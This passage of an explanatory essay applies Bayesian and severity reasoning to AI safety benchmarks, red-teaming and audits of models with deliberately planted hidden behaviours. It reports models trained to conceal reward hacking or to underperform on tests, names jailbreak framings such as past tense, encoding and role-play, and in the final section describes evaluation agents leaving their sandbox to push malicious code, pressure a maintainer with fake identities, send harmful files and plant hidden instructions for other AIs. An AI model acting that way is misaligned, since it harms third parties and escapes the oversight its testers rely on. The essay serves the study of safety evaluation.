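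The harm rate also depends on the judge. A stricter judge counts more answers as harmful, and Kaur points out that this can raise the measured rate of a rare harm enough for a benchmark to detect it. But a clean result becomes more informative only if the extra answers are more common in unsafe models. If a stricter judge flags an additional 1% of answers from both models in the AdvBench example, a clean result still provides only about 0.38 bits, and the safe model's chance of a clean result falls from 77% to 0.4%. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent judgments of harmfulness make safety claims less reliable and harder to compare. Two developers who both report clean results may therefore have ruled out different things.

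### When one harmful output outweighs a clean result

The probability of exactly one harmful answer in n prompts is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) at a harm rate of p. Dividing the unsafe model's probability by the safe model's gives the likelihood ratio:

(u/s) × ((1 − u)/(1 − s))^(n − 1)

For AdvBench at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for exactly one harmful answer is 2 × 0.77, or 1.54. This result provides 0.625 bits of evidence that the model is unsafe, while a clean result provides only 0.375 bits of evidence that it is safe. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates and adds the direction of the evidence.

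| Unsafe rate (safe rate is half) | Clean result in 520 prompts | One harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 bits for "safe" | 2.772 bits for "safe" |
| 0.5% | 1.882 bits for "safe" | 0.879 bits for "safe" |
| 0.1% | 0.375 bits for "safe" | 0.625 bits for "unsafe" |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits for "safe" | 0.963 bits for "unsafe" |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for "safe" | 0.996 bits for "unsafe" |

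As both models' rates of harmful output fall, the evidence from a clean result approaches zero. The evidence from one harmful output approaches one bit, because the unsafe model is twice as likely as the safe one to produce it.

The two results carry equal evidence when the unsafe rate is about

ln(u/s) / (2n × (1 − s/u))

When s is half of u, this crossing rate simplifies to 0.69/n, or 0.13% for AdvBench. At that rate, the unsafe model has about an even chance of passing the test. Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure.

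This is correct about the number of bits but easy to misread. When the unsafe model's failure rate is more than twice the crossing rate, or above 0.27% for AdvBench, a clean result and a single harmful answer both favour the safe model. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the tester should expect 5.2 harmful answers from the unsafe model and 2.6 from the safe one. A single harmful answer is fewer than either would usually give, and even three would slightly favour the safe model. A single failure counts against the model, but less strongly than a clean result counts in its favour, only when the unsafe rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

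A harmful output that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of producing it. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model is incapable, since a capable model that rarely produces the output would very probably pass. Kaur warns against comparing evidence about capability with evidence about rates. In one example, this comparison makes a failure look eighteen times as strong as a clean result, when the correct ratio for the same pair of rates is 1.7.

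### How much evidence a release requires

The target τ should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the posterior odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1/L. By Bayes' rule, a clean result therefore justifies release if its likelihood ratio is at most

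τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To justify release, a test with no harmful outputs must divide the odds that the model is unsafe by 100. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it does so 0.01% of the time.

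The prior odds matter as much as the costs. With the same costs but prior odds of 1 to 9, the regulator would need only 478 prompts at 1%. With prior odds of 1 to 100, no test would be necessary. A developer and a regulator who agree about the costs can therefore disagree about whether the model needs testing at all. The formula is useful mainly because they have to state their prior odds to use it.

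Treating a wrong release as 100 times worse than a needless delay also fits awkwardly with harm rates that differ by a factor of two. Suppose that a model's harm is proportional to its harm rate, and that releasing either model on time would bring the same benefit. The loss from wrongly releasing the unsafe model is its harm minus that benefit, and the loss from needlessly delaying the safe model is the benefit minus half that harm. The first loss is 100 times the second only if the benefit exceeds the safe model's harm by about 1%, so even the safe model would be barely worth releasing. A regulator who uses a ratio of 100 probably has in mind a much larger difference between safe and unsafe models. If the safe rate were a hundredth of the unsafe one, the number of prompts required at an unsafe rate of 0.1% would fall from 9,204 to about 4,650.

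### Replacing two rates with a full prior

The choice of safe rate has only a limited effect on how much evidence a clean result provides. For AdvBench and an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a clean result provides 0.375 bits if the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, 0.68 bits if it is a tenth, and 0.75 bits if a safe model never produces harm. Comparing rates a factor of two apart therefore understates the evidence by at most half, and rare harms still require very large benchmarks.

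The evidence from a harmful output changes much more. It is 0.625 bits if the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, 2.6 bits if the safe rate is a tenth of it, and conclusive if a safe model never produces harm. The crossing rate rises from 0.13% to 0.25% when the safe rate is a tenth of the unsafe rate, and there is no crossing rate when a safe model never produces harm. Kaur's claim about when a clean result outweighs a failure therefore depends on how the tester defines a safe model.

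A tester who doesn't want to choose two rates can spread the prior over many. Suppose the tester considers five harm rates, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, equally likely. The table applies Bayes' rule to three possible test results.

| Harm rate | Before the test | After 520 clean prompts | After one harmful output in 520 | After 100,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 0% |
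| 0.1% | 20% | 16.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 28.1% | 1.3% | 28.9% |
| 0.0001% | 20% | 28.2% | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| Average harm rate | 0.22% | 0.021% | 0.15% | 0.0004% |

The 520 clean prompts reduce the expected harm rate tenfold, almost entirely by ruling out the rate of 1%. They hardly distinguish between the three lowest rates, which remain nearly equally probable. This is consistent with Kaur's account of what a benchmark of this size can and can't do. If "unsafe" means a rate of 0.1% or more, the clean result provides 1.7 bits of evidence that the model is safe, and one harmful output provides 3.2 bits that it is unsafe. With this prior, the harmful output is the stronger evidence, even though the possible rates include 1%, at which Kaur ranks the clean result higher.

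The prior can be less vague. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to score language models, allows either a uniform prior or one based on earlier evidence about the model's performance. Results for a developer's previous models are an obvious source, but results can change quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that clearly violate the company's rules. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%. If the prompts were comparable, the harm rate fell from 1.24% to 0.22%, a factor of nearly six. A prior centred on the previous model should be wide enough to allow for a change of that size in either direction.

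### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated what eight suites of safety tests could detect, using only the number of prompts in each. The power figures in the table, which come from 8,000 simulated tests, are the chance of a statistically significant result when one model's harm rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%. The other columns are for a single model that produces no harmful output, and the HarmBench entries in those columns follow from Kaur's formulas.

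| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Chance of a clean result at a 1% harm rate | Chance of a clean result at 0.1% | 95% upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | Nearly 0% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

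None of the eight reached 80% power at a harm rate of 1%, which would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of them had adequate power. Seven of the eight could keep an unsafe model's chance of a clean result below 5% if its harm rate was 1%, since that takes only 299 prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of them has.

A suite can thus be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below 1% but too small to compare two models. The comparison is harder because both rates are uncertain and similar. Kaur's simulation also draws the two models' results independently. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a report by Miller at Anthropic that recommends paired comparisons, in which both models answer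 the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, pairing removes some of the noise, so the comparison needs fewer prompts than Kaur's figure.

The audit measures the size of the suites rather than their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them on each suite, and two of the suites in the table don't test for harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much, so a clean result would mean the model had refused none of them. SafetyBench, used here in a Chinese version, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur includes both because people cite all eight suites to support decisions to release a model, but only the rows for AdvBench and HarmBench can be read as results about harmful output.

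Kaur recommends that developers report the upper limit, which they can calculate from numbers they already have. After a clean run on AdvBench, they would report that the harm rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 174. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and cases tested. None of the nine reports indicated how strongly results on similar prompts were correlated.

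### Prompts that resemble each other

Benchmarks often contain many prompts built from one template or paraphrases of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten paraphrases provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If prompts come in families of m and the results within a family have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is

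n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 500 prompts count as about 147. Kaur notes that this formula is only approximate for a clean result, because it comes from the variance of an average. A better method lets each family have its own harm rate and uses the beta-binomial distribution.

The two methods can give quite different answers. With 20 families of 25 prompts, an unsafe model with an average harm rate of 1% has a 0.7% chance of a clean result if the prompts are independent, 23% if we use the effective number of 147, and 8% under the beta-binomial model. Under that model, a clean result provides 1.8 bits of evidence for a safe rate of 0.5% over the unsafe rate of 1%, compared with 3.6 bits for independent prompts. Clustering therefore removes about half the evidence, which is a serious loss but smaller than the 71% that the design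 effect suggests.

It can be hard to tell what a developer counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports a test on 328 harmful prompts, in which the evaluation rated four of the model's responses as more harmful than a standard refusal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported this at the time as four harmful responses to more than 300 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a harm rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

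But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and that the four flagged items are prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples. A harm rate near one half on that prompt and near zero on most others means that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, so five of them are far from five independent trials.

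### From test prompts to real use

These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the benchmark. They also treat its 520 prompts as a random sample from a larger population, although nobody drew them that way. Kaur uses an example to show that a clean result, taken alone, puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to every prompt of one kind and to no others. If the benchmark contains almost no prompts of that kind, the model will pass, even if nearly every real user sends them. Running more prompts from the same source would not help.

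To limit the harm rate in real use, the tester needs an assumption that links the test to real use, such as that no prompt is more than W times as common in use as in the test. The importance weight P(x)/Q(x) is then never more than W, so the harm rate in use is at most W times the rate in the test. A run on AdvBench with no harmful outputs limits the test rate to 0.57% with 95% confidence. If W is 10, the limit for real use is 5.7%, and if W is 174 or more, the test gives no useful limit. The assumption fails for kinds of prompt that the benchmark leaves out. If such prompts make up 5% of real use, the tester can't bring the limit below 5% without some other reason to think the model handles them safely.

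Kaur tried to measure how much benchmark prompts differ from real ones by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

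This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary conversations, which they were never intended to do. Most users rarely ask for help with a crime, so a model's harm rate over all real prompts could well be lower than its rate on AdvBench. For severe harms, the important comparison is with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Published attacks succeed by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A benchmark of plainly worded requests can therefore overstate how often people seek harmful answers while underrepresenting the effort some of them make. Kaur would collect real attacks before enlarging the benchmarks, which seems right, since more prompts of the same kind would only refine an estimate for the wrong population.

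The harm rate also depends on how people reach the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the programming interface that other companies build on. The system prompt on claude.ai (standing instructions placed before each conversation) includes safety guidance, while the tests through the interface used no system prompt. Applying a clean result from one setting to the other requires a separate linking assumption.

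### Models of prompts and categories

A single harm rate for a whole benchmark also hides differences between prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, run each prompt many times and give it its own pass rate with a separate Beta prior. They can then use the posteriors for all the prompts to calculate a distribution for any summary, such as the average pass rate, the lowest pass rate, or the number of prompts whose pass rate is above some threshold.

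They applied this to GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench, counting a refusal as a pass. For most of the prompts, the refusal rate appeared to be above 95%. But there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time, so an attacker who found that prompt could get a harmful answer on almost every attempt. A single run can show that the model fails on a prompt, but not how often.

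Repeated runs are expensive, so Kher and colleagues use the results so far to pick the prompt whose next answer should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed the threshold. On two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, this method needed 43 to 44% fewer runs on average than cycling through the prompts in order. On JailbreakBench, it had no clear advantage at a threshold of 95%, because most prompts behaved alike and each needed many runs to confirm such a high refusal rate. At thresholds of 80% or less, it needed 54 to 84% fewer runs.

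Using a separate prior for each prompt has a drawback when failures are rare. Under a uniform prior, a prompt that a model refuses in all of 50 runs still has a 7% chance of a refusal rate of 95% or less. If the model refused all 100 prompts in every run, the expected number with refusal rates above 95% would be only 93. The shortfall of seven would come entirely from the prior, because the calculation doesn't use the results from 99 prompts as evidence about the hundredth.

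Hierarchical models use that information by giving related prompts or categories a common prior and estimating it from all their results. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, is designed for evaluations with few results, since a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In its analysis of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, AI models tended to solve a given task either always or never. A beta-binomial model fitted those results better than a binomial one, which is direct evidence that repeated runs of one task are not independent trials.

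Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide a model's work into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++. They model the success rates of subdomains in the same domain as draws from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν, where ν is the number of imaginary trials the distribution counts as. They use the data to update both μ and ν.

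The same approach works for harm rates. Suppose related categories suggest an average harm rate of 0.2%, and we give that prior the weight of 500 imaginary prompts, one with a harmful answer. After 50 clean prompts in a new category, the estimated harm rate is 0.18%, compared with 1.9% from a uniform prior. If one of the 50 answers were harmful, the estimate would be only 0.36%, compared with 3.8% from the uniform prior.

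Pooling therefore helps if the categories are alike but is dangerous if the new one is an exception. When nearly every category has no harmful outputs, the data contain little information about ν, which governs how much the categories differ. The estimate for a rare and severe harm then depends largely on the analyst's prior for ν. An analyst who can't justify treating that harm like the others should give it its own domain.

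Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let a prior's parameters vary over intervals and report the resulting range of posteriors, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. Their example is three heads in ten coin flips, with a Beta prior whose two parameters can each lie between 1 and 3. The posterior mean can then be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.43 (the published range, 0.31 to 0.38, is too narrow). For a benchmark, an analyst might accept any Beta prior with a between ½ and 1 and b between 1 and 1,000. After 520 prompts with no harmful outputs, the estimated harm rate would range from 0.03% to 0.19%.

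Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. This is a demanding standard for a model with many users. With a uniform prior and no failures in 520 prompts, the chance of no failures in the next 10,000 prompts of the same kind is about 5%. The definition assumes that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover long conversations or agents whose early mistakes affect later steps.

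The method also weights each domain and subdomain by its share of real use, and can treat those shares as uncertain. This corrects for a benchmark that has, for instance, too many coding tasks and too few legal ones. The method still assumes that the test tasks within each subdomain are a random sample of what users ask.

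## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

A fixed list of prompts is a poor way to find a fault that appears only in particular circumstances, such as a bias towards one country's interests in policy discussions. Developers therefore also use audits, in which a person or an AI agent questions a model, follows up anything suspicious and reports any faults. This is adaptive testing, so the benchmark formulas don't apply to the individual prompts. An auditor can instead measure how often the whole procedure finds a fault known to be there.

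### What a clean audit proves

Let d be the audit's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. An unsafe model passes with probability 1 − d and an acceptably safe one with probability 1 − f, so the likelihood ratios are:

clean audit: (1 − d)/(1 − f)

alarm: d/f

Kaur applies the first formula to red-teaming campaigns, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If a campaign has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, a clean result is nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%.

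If the false alarm rate is 0.85 instead, a clean campaign provides only 0.58 bits, and five together provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign with the lower false alarm rate. If the detection and false alarm rates are equal, a clean result provides no evidence. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, but they show why the attack success rate that red teams often report is not enough to interpret a clean result, because it gives the detection rate at best and leaves out the false alarm rate.

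A false alarm rate of 0.85 is plausible if any harmful answer counts as an alarm, because a patient attacker can get a harmful answer from almost any model. Auditors can lower the rate by stating beforehand which fault they are looking for, or how serious a finding must be to count.

### The campaign as the trial

If an expert sends a model 100 prompts, choosing each one in light of the previous answers, and finds nothing, Kaur counts this as one trial, because the prompts are not independent and the two rates describe the campaign as a whole. Applying the rates to each prompt would give 317 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, dividing the odds by a 96-digit number.

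To get a second trial, the auditors have to start again with a different operator or random seed, and carry nothing over from the first. Even then, both campaigns may miss the same faults. If a procedure always finds half of all possible faults and never finds the other half, its detection rate is 50%, but ten clean campaigns provide no more evidence than one.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

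To measure the detection rate, auditors need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the faults. The Warwick trial of automotive software used planted errors in the same way.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit run as a game. The researchers used a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and trained it to conceal that objective. Teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

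Three in four suggests a detection rate of 75%, but four teams are a small sample. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the detection rate is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of two thirds, so a similar team would miss the fault with probability one third. If we assume a false alarm rate of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a clean audit is

(1/3)/0.95 = 0.35

or about 1.5 bits of evidence that the model is safe. An observer who gave the fault a 10% chance before the audit would give it 3.8% afterwards. An alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 13 and raise the 10% to 60%.

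The assumed false alarm rate affects the alarm's likelihood ratio much more than the clean audit's. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% would cut the alarm's ratio from 13 to 3.3 but raise the clean audit's only from 0.35 to 0.42.

A second clean audit would add less than the first. Under the same posterior, two teams would both miss the fault with probability 1 in 7, rather than the 1 in 9 obtained by squaring one third, because the first team's miss is evidence that the fault is hard to find.

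The number of positive controls also limits how much one clean audit can show. If auditors find all of n planted faults, a uniform prior gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that they will miss the next one. A single clean audit can then divide the odds of a fault by no more than about n + 2, so auditors would have to detect about 98 planted faults out of 98 to divide the odds by 100. Reaching 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90% takes only 29 detections in 29 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% takes 59 acceptable models and no alarms.

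Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of controls. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. The resulting models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either with examples of good concealment alone or with those examples and a penalty for disclosure. Combining the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

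The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. In the best tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as raw text instead of answering as a chat assistant. The table shows how much evidence a clean audit would provide at some of the measured success rates, again assuming a false alarm rate of 5%.

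| Audit | Success rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean audit | Evidence for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool, document-trained models with the weaker concealment training | 86.6% | 0.14 | 2.8 bits |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.44 | 1.2 bits |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 0.68 | 0.6 bits |
| Average over tools, conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training | 22.2% | 0.82 | 0.3 bits |

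These likelihood ratios are probably too favourable to the audits. The agent had ten guesses, and the judge knew the right answer. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, and might dismiss the correct one.

The success rates also don't measure false alarms, since all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent had to list ten suspicions every time. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers would have to run the same agent on models without a planted fault and allow it to report nothing. Deciding which models count as faultless would be awkward, because Llama has quirks of its own that Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

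Some tools seem likely to raise the false alarm rate. One changed the model's internal activations to make its answers more honest, but the model then often reported faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Detection rates also varied widely from one behaviour to another. Among document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 40.2% of runs using ordinary chat. But when the behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. If the agent's detection rate were 40.2% for every behaviour, the chance of it missing a given behaviour in 16 straight runs would be about 1 in 3,700. At a detection rate of 1 in 16, the chance would be 36%.

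Changing the tool helped far more than repeating the audit could. With the best tool, the agent found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Another tool, which supplied transcripts from an automated auditing program called Petri, raised detection of excessive deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered detection of a bias about animal welfare from 60 to 37. A developer who can run several audits should therefore use different methods and measure the false alarm rate of the whole combination, since each method adds its own false alarms.

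### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted faults applies to a new model only if that model's faults are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect natural faults to be harder to find. They planted each behaviour by training on narrow material, and earlier research had found that such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that developed throughout training might not leave such a trace. The best tool may also have benefited from resembling the planting method, since it prompts a model to continue documents and did best on models trained on documents.

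Other planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained the models to conceal them, which a developer's ordinary training might never do. The same 14 behaviours were detected 51.3% of the time on average in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, so the way a fault got into a model can more than double the detection rate.

If an auditor thinks a natural fault is equally likely to resemble either group, the average detection rate is about 37%, and a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. After a clean audit, the probability that any remaining fault resembles the harder group rises from 50% to 62%. More clean audits would raise it further, because they mostly rule out the faults that this kind of audit is good at finding.

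Repeating an audit can lower the probability of a fault only so far if the audit can't find some faults at all. If an observer gives a 10% chance to a fault and thinks the procedure can't detect a fifth of the possible faults, the observer's probability of a fault will never fall below 2.2%, however many clean audits follow. The limit on confidence in self-driving cars whose failures might cluster arose in the same way.

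Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones with a planted fault, which was deliberate underperformance on tests. Kaur warns that a model that changes its behaviour when it recognises an audit will be harder to catch than the positive control. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

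Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which planted faults best resemble those of future models. Until somebody does, the detection rate on the hardest group of models is safer to use in Bayes' rule than the average rate.

### Severe testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses a related idea without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The severity of the test is the probability that the claim would have failed it if the claim were false.

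If an audit detects a fault two thirds of the time, the claim that a model lacks the fault passes with a severity of about 67%, since a faulty model would pass one time in three. For a benchmark, severity is calculated in the same way as the rule of three. After 520 clean prompts, the claim that the harm rate is below 0.57% has passed with 95% severity, but the claim that it is below 0.1% has passed with only 41%.

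Mayo objects to replacing such tests with likelihood ratios, which statisticians also call Bayes factors. One objection is that a ratio ignores any hypotheses left out of the comparison. A single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite factor, although it hardly tests the 90% figure. Mayo also objects that the ratio stays the same if the researchers chose their hypothesis after seeing the data, or kept collecting data until they liked the result. Both practices can make researchers likely to find apparent evidence for something false.

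Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) give the Bayesian reply in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They agree that the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how severe the test was, but say that researchers should account for severity when they design the test. Before collecting data, researchers should choose hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions. They should then calculate how much evidence to expect on average, in either direction, and how likely the test is to produce misleading evidence.

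Both of Kaur's campaigns flag 90% of unsafe models, but one also flags 10% of safe models and the other flags 85%. Starting from even odds, their expected yields are 3.17 bits and 0.15 bits respectively. A clean result would have a severity of 90% in either campaign, because an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing. Mayo's requirement that a test find evidence against a claim "just if" the claim is false also rules out frequent false alarms, but the severity figure alone doesn't depend on the false alarm rate, as the likelihood ratio does.

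Van Dongen and colleagues make a similar complaint using Mayo's example of a plant that discharges warm water. The average of 100 measurements is 152°F, with a standard error of one degree, and 153°F would be an emergency. The claim that the water is at least 153°F has a severity of only 16%, whether the normal temperature is 150°F or 100°F. They find this absurd, since water 52 degrees above normal clearly calls for action. But the measurements put the temperature at about 152°F in both cases, and the need for action comes from the prior and the cost of waiting. The example shows that a decision requires more than severity, but it doesn't show that the 16% is wrong for these measurements.

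Mayo replies that van Dongen and colleagues give severity no role once the data have been collected. On their account, a badly designed test that happens to produce a large ratio would still count as strong evidence. They also calculate the risk of misleading evidence by assuming that one chosen competitor is true, but a claim can be false in many other ways.

A mathematical result limits how much harm a flexible stopping rule can do. Suppose the tester fixes two exact hypotheses in advance, "safe" and "unsafe", and consider every possible record that is at least c times as probable if the model is safe. If the model is in fact unsafe, the total probability of those records is

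Σ P(record given unsafe) ≤ (1/c) × Σ P(record given safe) ≤ 1/c

A tester who keeps testing an unsafe model until it looks safe has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of safety. Mayo accepts this but points out that it requires two exact hypotheses, named beforehand, one of which is true. If "unsafe" covers many harm rates, the limit holds only on average over the prior, and a model with one particular rate may have a greater than 1 in 20 chance of misleading the tester.

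The stopping rule doesn't help a reader who sees only part of the record. Suppose a developer commissions five independent audits, each with a detection rate of two thirds, and publishes one clean result. A reader who thinks it was the only audit will use the likelihood ratio of 0.35. A faulty model would pass at least one of the five with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, and a safe model almost certainly would, so the correct ratio is 0.87. Selective publication reduces the evidence from 1.5 bits to 0.2.

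Mayo is therefore right that how people obtain and report a result matters. A Bayesian can account for this by calculating the probability of what the reader was shown, rather than of the audit result alone, but needs to know how many audits there were. Both approaches give developers a reason to register audits in advance and publish every result.

### Ten runs out of 122

Tests can also reveal faults that nobody planted. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were supposed to solve a challenge inside a simulated computer network, but in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 actions on the live internet.

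In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a human maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant for other AI systems, and left accounts behind for later agents to use. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

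Suppose two analysts had each expected such behaviour in 1 run out of 1,000. One held this view firmly, with a prior of Beta(1, 999), which is equivalent to 1,000 imaginary runs. The other held it loosely, with a prior of Beta(0.1, 99.9), which is equivalent to 100.

| Prior | Mean before | After 0 in 122 | After 1 in 122 | After 10 in 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.98% |
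| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50% | 4.5% |

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate, which here is 8.2% (ten failures in 122 real runs). The observed rate gets 11% of the weight for the first analyst and 55% for the second. Their estimates are therefore close to 1% and 4.5%, and their 95% intervals, roughly 0.5 to 1.6% and 2 to 8%, don't overlap.

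The data can also help to choose between the priors. Ten or more failures had a probability of about 1 in 6 billion under Beta(1, 999) and 1 in 19,000 under Beta(0.1, 99.9). Exactly ten were about 180,000 times as probable under the second, looser prior, so someone who had given the two priors equal weight would now put almost all of it on the second analyst's. But the result was very surprising under both, so an analyst should ask whether the prior described these runs at all. A belief about ordinary use would have been a poor guide to a test like this one.

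AISI measured the 1% and 4.5% rates under deliberately permissive conditions, so neither is a deployment rate. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, a combination that isn't available to the public. In several runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI points out that this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed.

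The runs were not independent trials either. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left. The two Beta calculations assume independence, so their intervals are too narrow.

The total also combines seven models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. With the looser prior, the estimate is 6.4% for Mythos 5 and 0.07% for the other five as a group. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with no change in how any model behaved.

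The count of ten may be too low. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and it then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Nobody had measured the detection rate of the procedure used in those evaluations, so their apparently clean record was weak evidence that earlier agents had stayed within bounds.

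The ten runs show that these agents are capable of such behaviour, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. To estimate a deployment rate, an analyst would need to know how often agents in real use face a very hard task with open internet access and no filters, and how they behave the rest of the time.

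## Estimating rare model failures that no test has shown

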